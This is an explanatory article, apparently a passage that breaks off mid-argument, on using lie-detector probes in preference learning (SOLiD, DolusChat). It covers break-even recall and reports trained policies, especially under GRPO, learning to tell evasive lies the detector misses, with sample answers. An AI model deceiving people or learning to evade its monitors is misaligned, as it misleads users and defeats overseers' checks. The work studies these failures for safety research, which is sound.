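# Lie-detector recall and whether training produces honest models or undetected lying

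## How a lie detector enters training, and what its recall measures

A lie detector for a language model is a classifier that scores how likely the model's answer is to be deceptive. Developers can use one to flag deceptive answers from a finished model. They can also use one during training, so that answers it flags get a lower reward than answers it passes. This second use is contentious because it may teach the model either to answer honestly or to tell lies the detector misses. The general hazard, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law. The outcome seems likely to depend heavily on the detector's recall, which is the share of lies it catches.

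Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies by the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with detectors of varying recall and measured how often the trained models lied. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on much larger models.

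### Preference learning

A chat model begins as a network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers teach it to answer questions, then adjust which answers it tends to give. Preference learning makes that adjustment using comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to one question and marks the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a model to follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They next fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model's scores.

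The model under training is the policy. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation; here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

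P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

How often the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the scores. The rate is about 73% for a gap of 1 and about 88% for a gap of 2.

Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases its scores without restraint tends to end up exploiting its errors. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. Training then maximises

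expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. With GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in their experiments, and the reward model scores each one. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. This is on-policy learning, since the policy learns from answers it has just produced and can find new ones that score well. DPO (direct preference optimization) works from a fixed set of answer pairs instead. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and needs no separate reward model. DPO is off-policy because the policy doesn't generate any of its own answers during training.

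Under both algorithms, the policy learns from the labellers' mistakes. A labeller who doesn't recognise a plausible falsehood will sometimes rank it above an honest answer, and the policy then learns to produce more falsehoods like it. In a plain-language account of their study, Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that having a trusted expert check every answer would fix this but costs far too much at the scale of modern training. A lie detector offers a way to have experts check only some of the answers.

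### The probe and its two kinds of error

The detector in both studies is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The probe uses logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the middle-layer activations at the end of the answer and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those from the deceptive answers used to train the probe.

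In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, an AI system curates a virtual museum, and its instructions reveal that an exhibit about a company's environmental achievements is fabricated. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the claims. The detector gives the answer that third-party audits have verified them a score of 0.99999. It gives a nearly identical sentence that denies the audits a score of about 3 in 100 trillion. The researchers then wrote a lie by hand that used words common in truthful answers, and it scored 0.07.

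The detector flags an answer when its score is above the decision threshold. The handwritten lie scored 0.07, so the detector doesn't flag it at a threshold of 0.5 but does at 0.05. The lower threshold also flags any truthful answer that scores above 0.05.

Any threshold therefore produces two error rates. The miss rate is the share of lies the detector fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of truthful answers it flags. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of lies it flags, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Cundy and Gleave work through a case with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Applied to 1,000 lies and 1,000 truthful answers, those rates give the following counts.

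| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 800 caught | 200 missed | 1,000 |
| Truths | 10 wrongly flagged | 990 passed | 1,000 |

Recall is calculated from the top row alone. It differs from the share of flags that are correct, which here is 800 out of 810. With 100 lies and 1,900 truths, the same detector would catch 80 lies and wrongly flag 19 truths, so about a fifth of its flags would be wrong even though its recall was still 80%. Recall also depends on which lies it is measured on. Researchers usually report headline recall, which is measured on a fixed set of lies written in advance, and a trained policy may not tell lies like those.

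Raising the threshold flags fewer truthful answers but misses more lies. When Cundy and Gleave set it for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall was about 68%; at 1% it was about 91%. Getting recall above 99% took a false-positive rate of more than 10%. Out of 1,000 truthful answers and 1,000 lies, the 0.1% setting wrongly flags one truthful answer and misses about 320 lies, while the setting with recall above 99% wrongly flags more than 100 truthful answers and misses fewer than ten lies. Scores cluster near the two ends of the scale, so the thresholds can look extreme. Recall of about 80% corresponded to a threshold of 0.999, so an answer could score 0.99 and still pass.

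So a developer can get almost any recall by accepting enough false alarms. In the experiments, the researchers vary recall by changing the threshold while keeping the same kind of probe.

### The SOLiD procedure

Cundy and Gleave's method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless they notice the deception. Expensive labellers recognise deception and prefer the truth.

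The test bed is DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that the researchers generated with commercial language models. Each example contains background facts, including at least one that is awkward, a user's question that touches on the awkward fact, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier context directly contradicts it, which keeps the labels unambiguous but leaves out subtler ways of misleading people.

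The researchers first train the probe on a small part of the data, 5% in the 2025 experiments, in which experts have labeled which answers are lies. They use most of these examples to fit the probe and hold out 325 to choose the threshold that gives the recall or false-positive rate they want.

The probe then scores the answers in the 90% of examples set aside for preference learning. Answers that score above the threshold go to a costly labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. The labellers' judgements determine which answer in each pair is chosen and which is rejected. In the experiments, a fixed rule rather than a person does both kinds of labelling, because DolusChat already records which reply is the lie.

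The rest of the training is standard. One pass of fine-tuning on the chosen answers produces the reference model. For GRPO, a reward model learns from the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and the policy then trains against its scores with a KL penalty. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs.

Training does not use the detector after the labelling step. The policy never receives the probe's score, and under GRPO the detector affects it only through a reward model trained on labels the detector helped determine. The policy can therefore learn to exploit the detector's misses only if the reward model has learned which kinds of lie tend to escape detection.

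The probe also reads the activations of the original model, from before any of this training, even when the researchers later use it to check the finished policy's answers. They feed the policy's text through the original model and score the resulting activations. A policy therefore cannot lower its score by changing its internal workings unless its text changes too. To check whether a probe tied to the old model gives misleading results for the new one, Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained it on the trained policies' own activations, for models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The measured rates of undetected deception stayed the same within error.

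Expert time is the reason to go to this trouble, and also the reason a developer might settle for modest recall. In a dataset of 120,000 answers of which a tenth are lies, 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate send 10,680 answers to the costly labellers, by Cundy and Gleave's formula. Put 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate into the same formula and the number rises to 22,680, nearly half of them truthful answers that needed no review. (A variant called SOLiD-Defer does away with the costly labellers by rejecting every flagged answer outright.)

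### What each answer earns

To turn the labellers' preferences into training data, both studies assign each answer a reward. They then use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the two rewards in a pair into the probability that the truthful answer is chosen.

| Answer | Detector | Labeller | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | misses it | cheap, and fooled | 2 |
| Truth | passes it | cheap | 1 |
| Truth | wrongly flags it | costly, and recognises the truth | 1 |
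| Lie | catches it | costly, and recognises the lie | −1 |

With these numbers, a missed lie beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons and a caught lie beats it in about 12%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also give 12% for caught lies. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for the same rewards, but a gap of 2 between the scores implies 12%. In standard SOLiD, a wrongly flagged truth keeps its full reward because the costly labeller overrules the detector, so the only harm from false positives is the money wasted on labelling.

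The values are a modelling choice and were not measured on real labellers. They were chosen for their order, in which a missed lie scores higher than the truth and a caught lie scores far lower. Any conclusion that depends on their exact sizes, such as the recall at which lying stops being advantageous on average, changes with them.

Under this order, a missed lie always gets the highest reward, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge when they introduce the method. Raising recall makes missed lies rarer but doesn't reduce their reward. At 99% recall, a missed lie still gets 2 and the truth still gets 1. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would get a mixture of 2s and −1s, and with high enough recall it would do better to tell the truth. But a policy that could tell which lies the detector would miss would get the most reward by telling only those. If it could find one for every question,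 the detector's average performance would hardly matter. Only a detector that caught every lie the policy could write would remove the incentive to lie.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that putting optimisation pressure on a monitoring tool generally seems unwise. They studied the method anyway because they expect developers to adopt something like it to save money, perhaps without seeing it as training against a detector. For example, giving human labellers a deception alarm to consult while they work amounts to SOLiD, even though it sounds harmless. The same people fill both labelling roles, since they are careful when the alarm sounds and easily fooled when it does not.

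A policy with an incentive to lie may still not learn to do so. It starts close to an honest model, and the KL penalty discourages it from going far. Undetected lies may be too rare in the labelled data for the reward model to learn what they have in common, and the policy may never produce them during training. To test whether the finished policy is honest, the researchers give it questions it has not seen before and have GPT-4o judge whether each answer is deceptive. The share of answers that are deceptive is the deception rate, and the share that are deceptive and also escape the detector is the undetected deception rate. A low deception rate means that training produced honesty, at least on questions of this kind, whereas a high rate made up mostly of undetected lies means that it produced evasion. If recall varies while the rewards stay fixed, at what recall, if any, does training still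 produce honesty?

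## The recall at which lying stops paying on average

A policy that couldn't tell in advance whether a lie would get past the detector would have to go by the average reward for lying, which falls as recall rises. In its simplest form, the argument that enough recall produces honesty has three premises:

1. The policy cannot tell which of its lies the detector will catch.
2. The detector catches each lie with probability r, its recall.
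3. Training favours whichever kind of answer has the higher expected reward.

If all three hold, there is a break-even recall, below which training favours lying and above which it favours honesty.

There is good theoretical support for assuming that training follows expected reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, much as in natural selection, kinds of answer with above-average scores become more common and the rest become rarer. The assumption that the policy can't predict the detector's misses is far less safe, and the behaviour of trained policies counts against it. In SOLiD, whether the policy can exploit those misses depends on the reward model. A reward model that can't distinguish missed lies from caught ones can do no better than give them all the same score, somewhere between the reward for a missed lie and the reward for a caught one. Every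 lie then gets roughly the average reward, so the policy never gambles on whether an individual lie will be caught.

### Break-even in rewards

Let U be the reward for a missed (undetected) lie, T the reward for the truth and D the reward for a caught (detected) lie. Then

expected reward of a lie = rD + (1 − r)U

Setting this equal to T and solving for r gives

break-even recall = (U − T) / (U − D)

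Both FAR.AI studies give a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. At recall r, a lie therefore earns 2 − 3r on average, which equals the reward for the truth when r is 1/3. At that recall, the detector catches one lie in three on average, and the two points lost on that lie, compared with telling the truth, offset the one point gained on each of the other two.

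Cundy and Gleave give the expected-reward formula in an appendix and apply it to a policy that is "unable to fool the lie detector". They calculate that a lie earns −0.4 at 80% recall and note that this doesn't depend on how common lies are in the data. They don't solve for the break-even recall, so the figure of 1/3 is an extension of their formula.

The break-even recall depends on how the gain from an undetected lie compares with the loss from a detected one. If an undetected lie earned 5 instead of 2, the gain would be 4, the loss would still be 2, and the break-even recall would rise to 2/3.

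Cundy and Gleave use the formula to compare the detector with spot checks, in which experts review the same number of answers but pick them at random. The recall of a spot check is the share of answers that experts review. In a dataset of 120,000 answers, they would have to review 40,000 before lying stopped paying. A detector requires far fewer reviews. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of the answers are lies, and experts label 3,000 answers to find 300 lies for training the probe. The probe then catches 80% of lies with a 5% false-positive rate, so experts review another 15,000 answers. If they spread those 18,000 reviews at random, the average reward for a lie would be 1.55 by the formula (the paper prints 1.475), and lying would pay. Using the detector to select answers for review lowers the average reward to −0.4.

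Spot checks do have the advantage of satisfying the first premise exactly. Nothing in the text of an answer reveals whether an expert will review it, whereas the lies a detector misses may have something in common.

### Break-even in preferences

The standard reward model never sees rewards of 2 or −1, only the labellers' choices between answers. So it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the probabilities of those choices, which are 73% for a missed lie against the truth and 12% for a caught one:

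chance that the lie wins = 0.73(1 − r) + 0.12r

This falls to 50% when r is about 0.38. A reward model that couldn't distinguish caught lies from missed ones would then score lies and truths equally.

| Recall | Average reward of a lie (truth earns 1) | How often the lie beats the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 73% |
| 0.20 | 1.40 | 61% |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 53% |
| 0.38 | 0.86 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |
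| 0.70 | −0.10 | 30% |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | 24% |
| 0.90 | −0.70 | 18% |
| 0.99 | −0.97 | 13% |

The break-even recall is higher here because the Bradley-Terry formula compresses large reward gaps. A caught lie loses twice as much reward as a missed lie gains. But compared with an even match, a missed lie is chosen 23 percentage points more often and a caught lie 38 points less often, so the drop is only about 1.6 times the gain.

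Each calculation fits one of the reward models that Cundy and Gleave trained. Their default model learns from choices. They also tried a categorical model, which learns to predict the assigned rewards and outputs the expected value. If neither model distinguished caught lies from missed ones, the default model would score lies and truths equally at a recall of 0.38, and the categorical model would do so at 1/3.

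Cundy and Gleave print 5% where the figure should be 12%. A gap of 3 points, which is the gap between a caught lie and a missed lie, would give about 5%, so they may have compared the wrong pair. The error makes little difference to the break-even recall, which would be 0.34 with 5%. It matters more later in the paper, where they draw a comparison with a policy that lies exactly as often as the labellers prefer lies. They say this policy's deception rate falls in a straight line from 73% at zero recall to 5% at full recall, but the lower end should be 12%.

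### When flagged truths lose reward too

So far, false positives haven't entered the calculation, because a flagged truth keeps its reward in standard SOLiD. In SOLiD-Defer it earns the same −1 as a caught lie. If f is the false-positive rate, the truth now earns (1 − f)T + fD on average, and honesty pays better than lying only if

r > [(U − T) + f(T − D)] / (U − D)

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the right-hand side is (1 + 2f)/3, which is 0.34 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.40 at 10% and 0.50 at 25%. Working with choices instead of rewards gives similar figures, including 0.42 at 10%.

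Cundy and Gleave's probe has recall well above these levels. It catches about 91% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the break-even recall is 0.34. Lowering the decision threshold until the probe catches 99% raises the false-positive rate to at least 10% and the break-even to at least 0.40, so nearly all of the extra recall is needed to offset the extra false positives. At a false-positive rate of 25%, recall is 99.8% but the break-even is 0.50, so the margin between them is smaller than it was at 91% recall. Under SOLiD-Defer, a developer who maximises recall alone can therefore weaken the model's incentive to be honest.

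If a missed lie earned the same reward as the truth, U would equal T and the condition would reduce to r > f, so the detector would only have to flag a larger share of lies than of truths.

### The same condition for noisy verifiers

Rad and colleagues reached this condition from a different direction. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code. It gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the researchers wanted to know when those mistakes merely slow learning and when they reverse it. Their answer depends on a single quantity, known as Youden's index:

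J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

These terms mean the opposite for a lie detector, because a verifier's "positive" is an answer it accepts and a lie detector's is an answer it flags.

| What happens | Name for a verifier | Name for a lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer gets through | False positive | Miss |
| A good answer loses its reward | False negative | False positive |

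In the lie detector's terms, the verifier's true-positive rate is 1 − f and its false-positive rate is 1 − r. Subtracting the second from the first gives J = r − f, which is positive exactly when r is greater than f.

To see why J matters, suppose that a policy gives bad answers with probability p. GRPO divides each answer's lead over its group's average by the spread of the rewards, σ, so good answers come out ahead of bad ones by J/σ on average. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, p changes at the rate

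−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Apart from J, every factor is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives each kind of answer. A positive J therefore drives bad answers towards zero, and a negative J makes them take over. When J is zero the policy drifts in no particular direction. The size of J affects only the speed, so a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as a perfect verifier. Adding a KL penalty softens this result. The policy then settles at a mixture, with fewer bad answers than the reference model if J is positive and more if it is negative.

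Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random to produce different error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Bad answers rejected (r) | Good answers rejected (f) | J | Problems solved after training |
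|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The two rows with J = 0.3 also suggest that letting bad answers through does more harm than rejecting good ones, even when J is the same. But the runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they can't confirm that every positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy.

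Other studies have mostly found the same, as long as the errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that moderate random errors delayed learning on arithmetic problems but had little effect on the final result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report the same tendency, with some exceptions, in a survey of 58 studies. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

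Egashira and colleagues also tested errors that a policy could learn to trigger, by making the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. Models learned to exploit some of these words, but when a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's smaller advantage. The result fits the premise that training responds to a behaviour's average reward, not its maximum possible reward.

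A lie detector has to meet a stricter condition than a verifier. A bad answer that a verifier misses earns the same reward as a good one, but in SOLiD a missed lie earns 2 and the truth earns 1. If a verifier flagged half of all answers at random, J would be 0 and training would favour neither good nor bad answers. If a lie detector did the same under SOLiD-Defer, a lie would earn 0.5 on average and the truth would earn 0, so training would favour lying. Honesty earns more on average only if recall exceeds the false-positive rate by more than a third of the distance from that rate to 1.

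### Raising the penalty

If lying earns too much reward, a developer can also raise the penalty for getting caught. With D at −10 instead of −1, the break-even recall in standard SOLiD is 1/12, so even a detector that missed nine lies in ten would remove the average advantage of lying.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Catching people is expensive, so on this view the cheapest way to deter crime is to catch very few offenders and punish them very severely. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition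 to non-expected utility theory*, list several reasons why this can fail in practice, including the harm that huge fines do to people who are wrongly convicted. SOLiD-Defer has a similar problem, because with D at −10 and a false-positive rate of 10%, a truthful answer earns −0.1 on average. Truthful answers still earn more than lies on average as long as recall is above about 0.18, but the policy also has a strong incentive to avoid truthful answers that resemble lies. However large the penalty, the break-even recall never falls below the false-positive rate.

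Severe penalties also achieve much less when the reward model learns from choices. A labeller who already rejects a caught lie 88% of the time has little room to reject it more often. Even if caught lies lost every comparison, missed lies would still win 73% of theirs, and the break-even recall would fall only from 0.38 to 0.32. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of conviction deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. Something similar is true in standard preference learning, because a comparison records which answer lost but not how bad it was. To get the full effect of a larger penalty, a developer would have to train the reward model on the rewards themselves, as Cundy and Gleave did with their categorical model, or apply the penalty directly during reinforcement learning.

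With the rewards used in the two studies, the break-even recall is 0.33 or 0.38 in standard SOLiD, depending on the method of calculation, and about 0.4 in SOLiD-Defer with a false-positive rate of 10%. A policy that lied blindly should therefore become honest at any recall above roughly 0.4, but Cundy and Gleave's policies switched to honesty at a recall nearer 0.7.

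## What happened when recall was varied

Cundy and Gleave tested how recall affects honesty by relabelling the same pairs of answers at several decision thresholds. They trained a new policy on each set of labels and counted how often it lied.

### The data and the starting model

Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote the examples in DolusChat from short outlines. Each outline gave the setting, the type of lie (omission, fabrication, exaggeration or minimisation) and a reason for lying, such as avoiding punishment. It also listed conditions that make a lie easier or harder to get away with, such as the questioner's seniority and how soon the facts will come out. The instructions asked for lies that a reasonable person would recognise with the full context and unlimited time. In the harder cases, someone who took only a quick look might miss them, and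 the careful and cheap labellers differ in roughly this way.

The dataset is broader than the researchers' definition of deception, which requires the context to contradict the answer directly. In one sample they gave the generating models, a commander asks a surveillance system whether he should know anything important before the next day's briefing. He has missed the deadline for a compulsory safety course, and his superiors are about to hear of it. The deceptive reply talks about bus maintenance and good passenger feedback. It misleads him by not mentioning the missed deadline, but it contains no plainly false statement. Omissions like this are harder to judge than outright denials, which affects how far the measured deception rates can be trusted.

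Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to chat and to be honest. Before any further training, it lied in about 22% of its answers to DolusChat questions. This surprised the researchers, who checked by hand and found that the lies were real. The model typically lied when the context said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie, or when the lie was harmless. After fine-tuning on the chosen answers, the model did not lie at a substantial rate, so a high deception rate at the end must come mainly from the preference learning that followed.

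### Setting the recall

Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's recall from about 35% to 99.8% by allowing false-positive rates from 0 to 25%. They had much less control at the low end. They chose each threshold using 325 held-out examples, and a threshold strict enough to flag none of the truthful answers in that sample still caught 50–60% of the lies. They would have needed thousands of held-out examples to set a lower recall reliably.

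The calculated break-even recall, 0.33 to 0.38, is therefore below the range in which recall could be set with any precision. The calculation predicts honest policies everywhere in that range, and the experiment can test that prediction, but it can't show whether policies become dishonest just below break-even.

They then measured each detector's recall again on the much larger preference dataset and grouped the results into steps of 0.05. A GRPO experiment took about 16 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and a DPO experiment took about six hours. They ran each condition at least twice with different random seeds, which changed only chance factors such as the order of the data.

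### Policies trained with GRPO

Under GRPO, policies trained at high recall were mostly honest, but the deception rate rose above 85% once recall fell below about 75%. *Avoiding AI Deception* (ChengCheng, ChrisCundy and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the study on the online forum LessWrong, reports less than 25% deception at recalls above 80% and more than 85% at recalls of 60–70%.

The researchers compared two of these policies on the same 100 questions. The one trained at 57% recall lied in 93% of its answers, and the one trained at 95% recall lied in 8%. The honest policy's detector scores were similar to those of the truthful answers in DolusChat. The dishonest policy's scores resembled those of neither the truthful nor the deceptive answers. Almost all were below the threshold used to label its training data, but many were far above the score of a typical truthful answer. A lower threshold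 would have caught many of these lies but produced more false positives.

The same pattern appeared across the whole range of recalls, with each policy's lies nearly always escaping detection at the threshold used in its own training. The researchers also scored every policy at a fixed threshold of 0.999, which gives about 80% recall on the dataset's lies. This caught more of the lies from policies trained at the lowest recalls. Those policies had been trained with thresholds above 0.999, which flag fewer lies, so some lies that escaped at the training threshold were caught at 0.999.

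Some answers show what this evasion looks like. The researchers put the question about the virtual museum's fabricated exhibit to a policy trained at about 68% recall. One answer said that the exhibit was based on public reports, that the goals were part of the company's verified strategy and that no independent verification was required. The detector scored it 0.0006, compared with 0.99999 for the dataset's flat claim that third-party audits had taken place. A blunter answer, which called the data verified, scored 0.12. A third, which the researchers labelled a partial truth, said that nobody had checked the claims but still presented the invented goals as the company's own. It scored about 0.000002.

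### How reliable the deception rates are

Answers like these are hard for any judge to classify, and GPT-4o had to label each one either truthful or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave tested it on 100 answers drawn at random from the policies they had examined closely, and its labels matched theirs on 91. After reviewing the nine disagreements, they decided that three of their own labels were wrong.

Later work suggests that the judge was too lenient with evasive answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model at 70% recall and had GPT-4o judge 200 of its answers twice. GPT-4o classified 57.5% of them as deceptive with the 2025 instructions and 74% with new instructions, which count omissions explicitly and allow a verdict of "ambiguous". The two verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a human annotator who couldn't see either verdict agreed with the new one on 28 of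 them. For the model before training, the new instructions made much less difference, raising the share classified as deceptive from 23.5% to 30%.

So the 2025 deception rates are probably too low, especially for policies that have learned to be evasive. The error hardly matters for a policy that lies 93% of the time, but it could matter for policies trained with recall slightly above the tipping point, some of which may have been less honest than they appeared. If so, the true tipping point is higher than the reported one and even further from the calculated break-even.

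### Policies trained with DPO

With DPO, by contrast, the deception rate rose gradually as recall fell. Cundy and Gleave report that it stayed under 25% at realistic recalls. A DPO policy trained at 82% recall lied in 15% of its answers.

Both algorithms used the same questions and the same chosen and rejected answers, so the difference comes from how they train the model. The researchers' main explanation is that a GRPO policy can generate several answers of its own and find ones that score well.

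A policy that lied exactly as often as the labellers prefer lies would lie in about 23% of its answers at 82% recall and 38% at 57% recall. The DPO policies were much closer to these rates than the GRPO policies were. They seem to have learned the labellers' overall preference without learning which lies the detector would miss. The tipping point is thus a feature of GRPO in this setting, and DPO did not produce one at the same recalls.

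### Where the switch happens

It is hard to say exactly where the GRPO policies switch, because Cundy and Gleave describe it differently in different places:

| Where they discuss it | Recall given for the switch |
|---|---|
| Main results on recall | about 70% |
| Comparison of GRPO with DPO | about 70%, then about 75% |
| Appendix on a stronger reward model | about 60% for the default reward model, 75% for the stronger one |

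Some of this may be loose wording, since lying could begin to increase at one recall and pass 85% at another. But the figure of 60% is hard to reconcile with the LessWrong summary, in which policies trained at 60–70% recall lied more than 85% of the time. The researchers also grouped the results in steps of 0.05, so a switch between two neighbouring groups could fairly be reported as either 70% or 75%. With as few as two seeds, they had little information about how much the result varies by chance. That matters most near a sharp switch, where one run might end up honest and the next dishonest.

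The location also depends on how the researchers train the policy. When Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, deception again fell as recall rose, but more gradually. Even with the 2025 judging instructions, their policy at 70% recall lied in 57.5% of its answers, well below the rates of 85% or more in the original study. They think the most important differences were probably their handling of the KL penalty and their reward model, which they trained for two passes through the data instead of four.

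All of these results come from one dataset, DolusChat. Cundy and Gleave expect recall to matter on other data too, but they expect the exact tipping point to change. DolusChat is unusual in at least two ways that could affect the tipping point. Every comparison is between a lie and the truth, whereas many comparisons in ordinary preference data would be between two honest answers. DolusChat also has no measure of how helpful an answer is. In practice, developers want cheap labellers because the labellers can tell a good honest answer from a poor one, and a policy could then earn more reward by improving its honest answers. In this experiment, the policy is rewarded for almost nothing except getting the right mix of truth and undetected lies.

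The switch probably occurred between 60% and 75% recall, more likely in the upper part of that range. The researchers recommend recall above 90% on the kind of answers the model will be trained to give, which leaves some room for error. They also recommend using an off-policy algorithm such as DPO, regularising strongly towards an honest reference model, and keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling process so that developers can check whether the policy has adapted to the detector. The 90% figure is a judgement based on these runs and isn't derived from the rewards.

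### Whether recall is the right measure

A reader of the LessWrong summary questioned the focus on recall. A detector that flags every answer has perfect recall, but its flags don't help identify the lies. If nearly all the answers are lies, even a detector with high recall and few false positives can pass more lies than honest answers. The reader proposed measuring the correlation between the detector's flags and actual deception, and predicted that high correlation would push a model towards honesty more than high recall would.

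With equal numbers of lies and truths, recall r and false-positive rate f, that correlation is

(r − f) / √[(r + f)(2 − r − f)]

The top of the fraction is Youden's index. For the study's probe, the formula gives roughly these values:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 99.8% | 0.77 |

The authors replied that no single statistic is enough, but that recall and the false-positive rate are the most useful pair for a company deciding whether to use a detector. The company's budget for investigating flagged answers limits how many false positives it can accept, and recall then measures the share of lies the detector catches within that limit. They agreed that correlation would probably matter if they compared different kinds of detector. In their experiment, however, they moved the threshold of one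 detector, and at the top of the range correlation fell while recall kept rising.

The results support the paper's claim that correlation does not decide the outcome. A detector with 75% recall and almost no false positives has a correlation of about 0.77, the same as the detector with 99.8% recall in the last row. Yet 75% recall is close to the tipping point, whereas policies trained with recall above 90% rarely lied.

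This is because false positives cost only money in standard SOLiD. If a detector flagged every answer, experts would check them all and no lie would earn more than −1, but the detector would save no money.

The objection is stronger against SOLiD-Defer, where nobody corrects the false positives. A detector that flagged everything would give every answer the same reward, so training would not favor the truth. In preliminary runs of this variant, Cundy and Gleave got mostly honest policies at 80–90% recall, but deception increased again above 90%, where false positives became common. Much of the increase came from a single policy, trained at 95% recall, that lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false positives may have given the reward model extra information about how the detector works. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not reproduce the increase, even with a detector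 that wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers. That detector caught 99% of lies, well above the break-even recall of 67% at that false-positive rate.

### The gap between calculation and result

Even the lowest estimate of the tipping point, 60%, is well above the calculated break-even of 33% or 38%. The three policies that the researchers examined closely can be set beside what the calculation gives for a lie told blindly:

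| Policy | Recall in training | Average reward of a blind lie (truth earns 1) | How often a blind lie beats the truth | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |

The second and third rows are roughly what one would expect, but the first is not. The same problem appears throughout the range from 60% to 70% recall. Policies trained there lied more than 85% of the time, even though a blind lie earns between 0.2 and −0.1 on average and loses at least 60% of its comparisons with the truth.

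Different reward values can't account for this. The researchers assigned the rewards themselves, so we know how strongly the labels favoured missed lies. Even if the cheap labellers had preferred a missed lie every time instead of 73% of the time, caught lies would still have won only 12% of their comparisons, and lies as a whole would have broken even with the truth at a recall of 0.57. So even the strongest preference for missed lies couldn't raise the blind break-even to 0.7 when the reward model learns from choices.

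Training at 57% recall produced a policy that lied about four times as often as the starting model, which lied in 22% of its answers. The starting model doesn't explain this either, since it was mostly honest and the KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from a reference model that was also mostly honest. If the detector had caught 57% of the policy's lies, the policy's average reward would have been about 0.34, compared with 1 for always telling the truth. But the researchers measured the 57% recall on the lies in DolusChat, and the detector missed nearly all of the policy's own lies.

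## Why average recall is not the recall the policy faces

A trained probe is a fixed formula, so it scores and classifies the same text the same way every time. If a detector has 80% recall on a particular set of lies, it catches the same lies, about 80% of the set, on every run and always misses the rest. The break-even calculation instead assumed that every lie had the same chance of being caught.

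A lie picked at random from that set has a one-in-five chance of being missed, but the randomness is in the choice of lie, not in the detector. A learner that knew something about which lies the detector misses could go undetected more often by choosing those lies.

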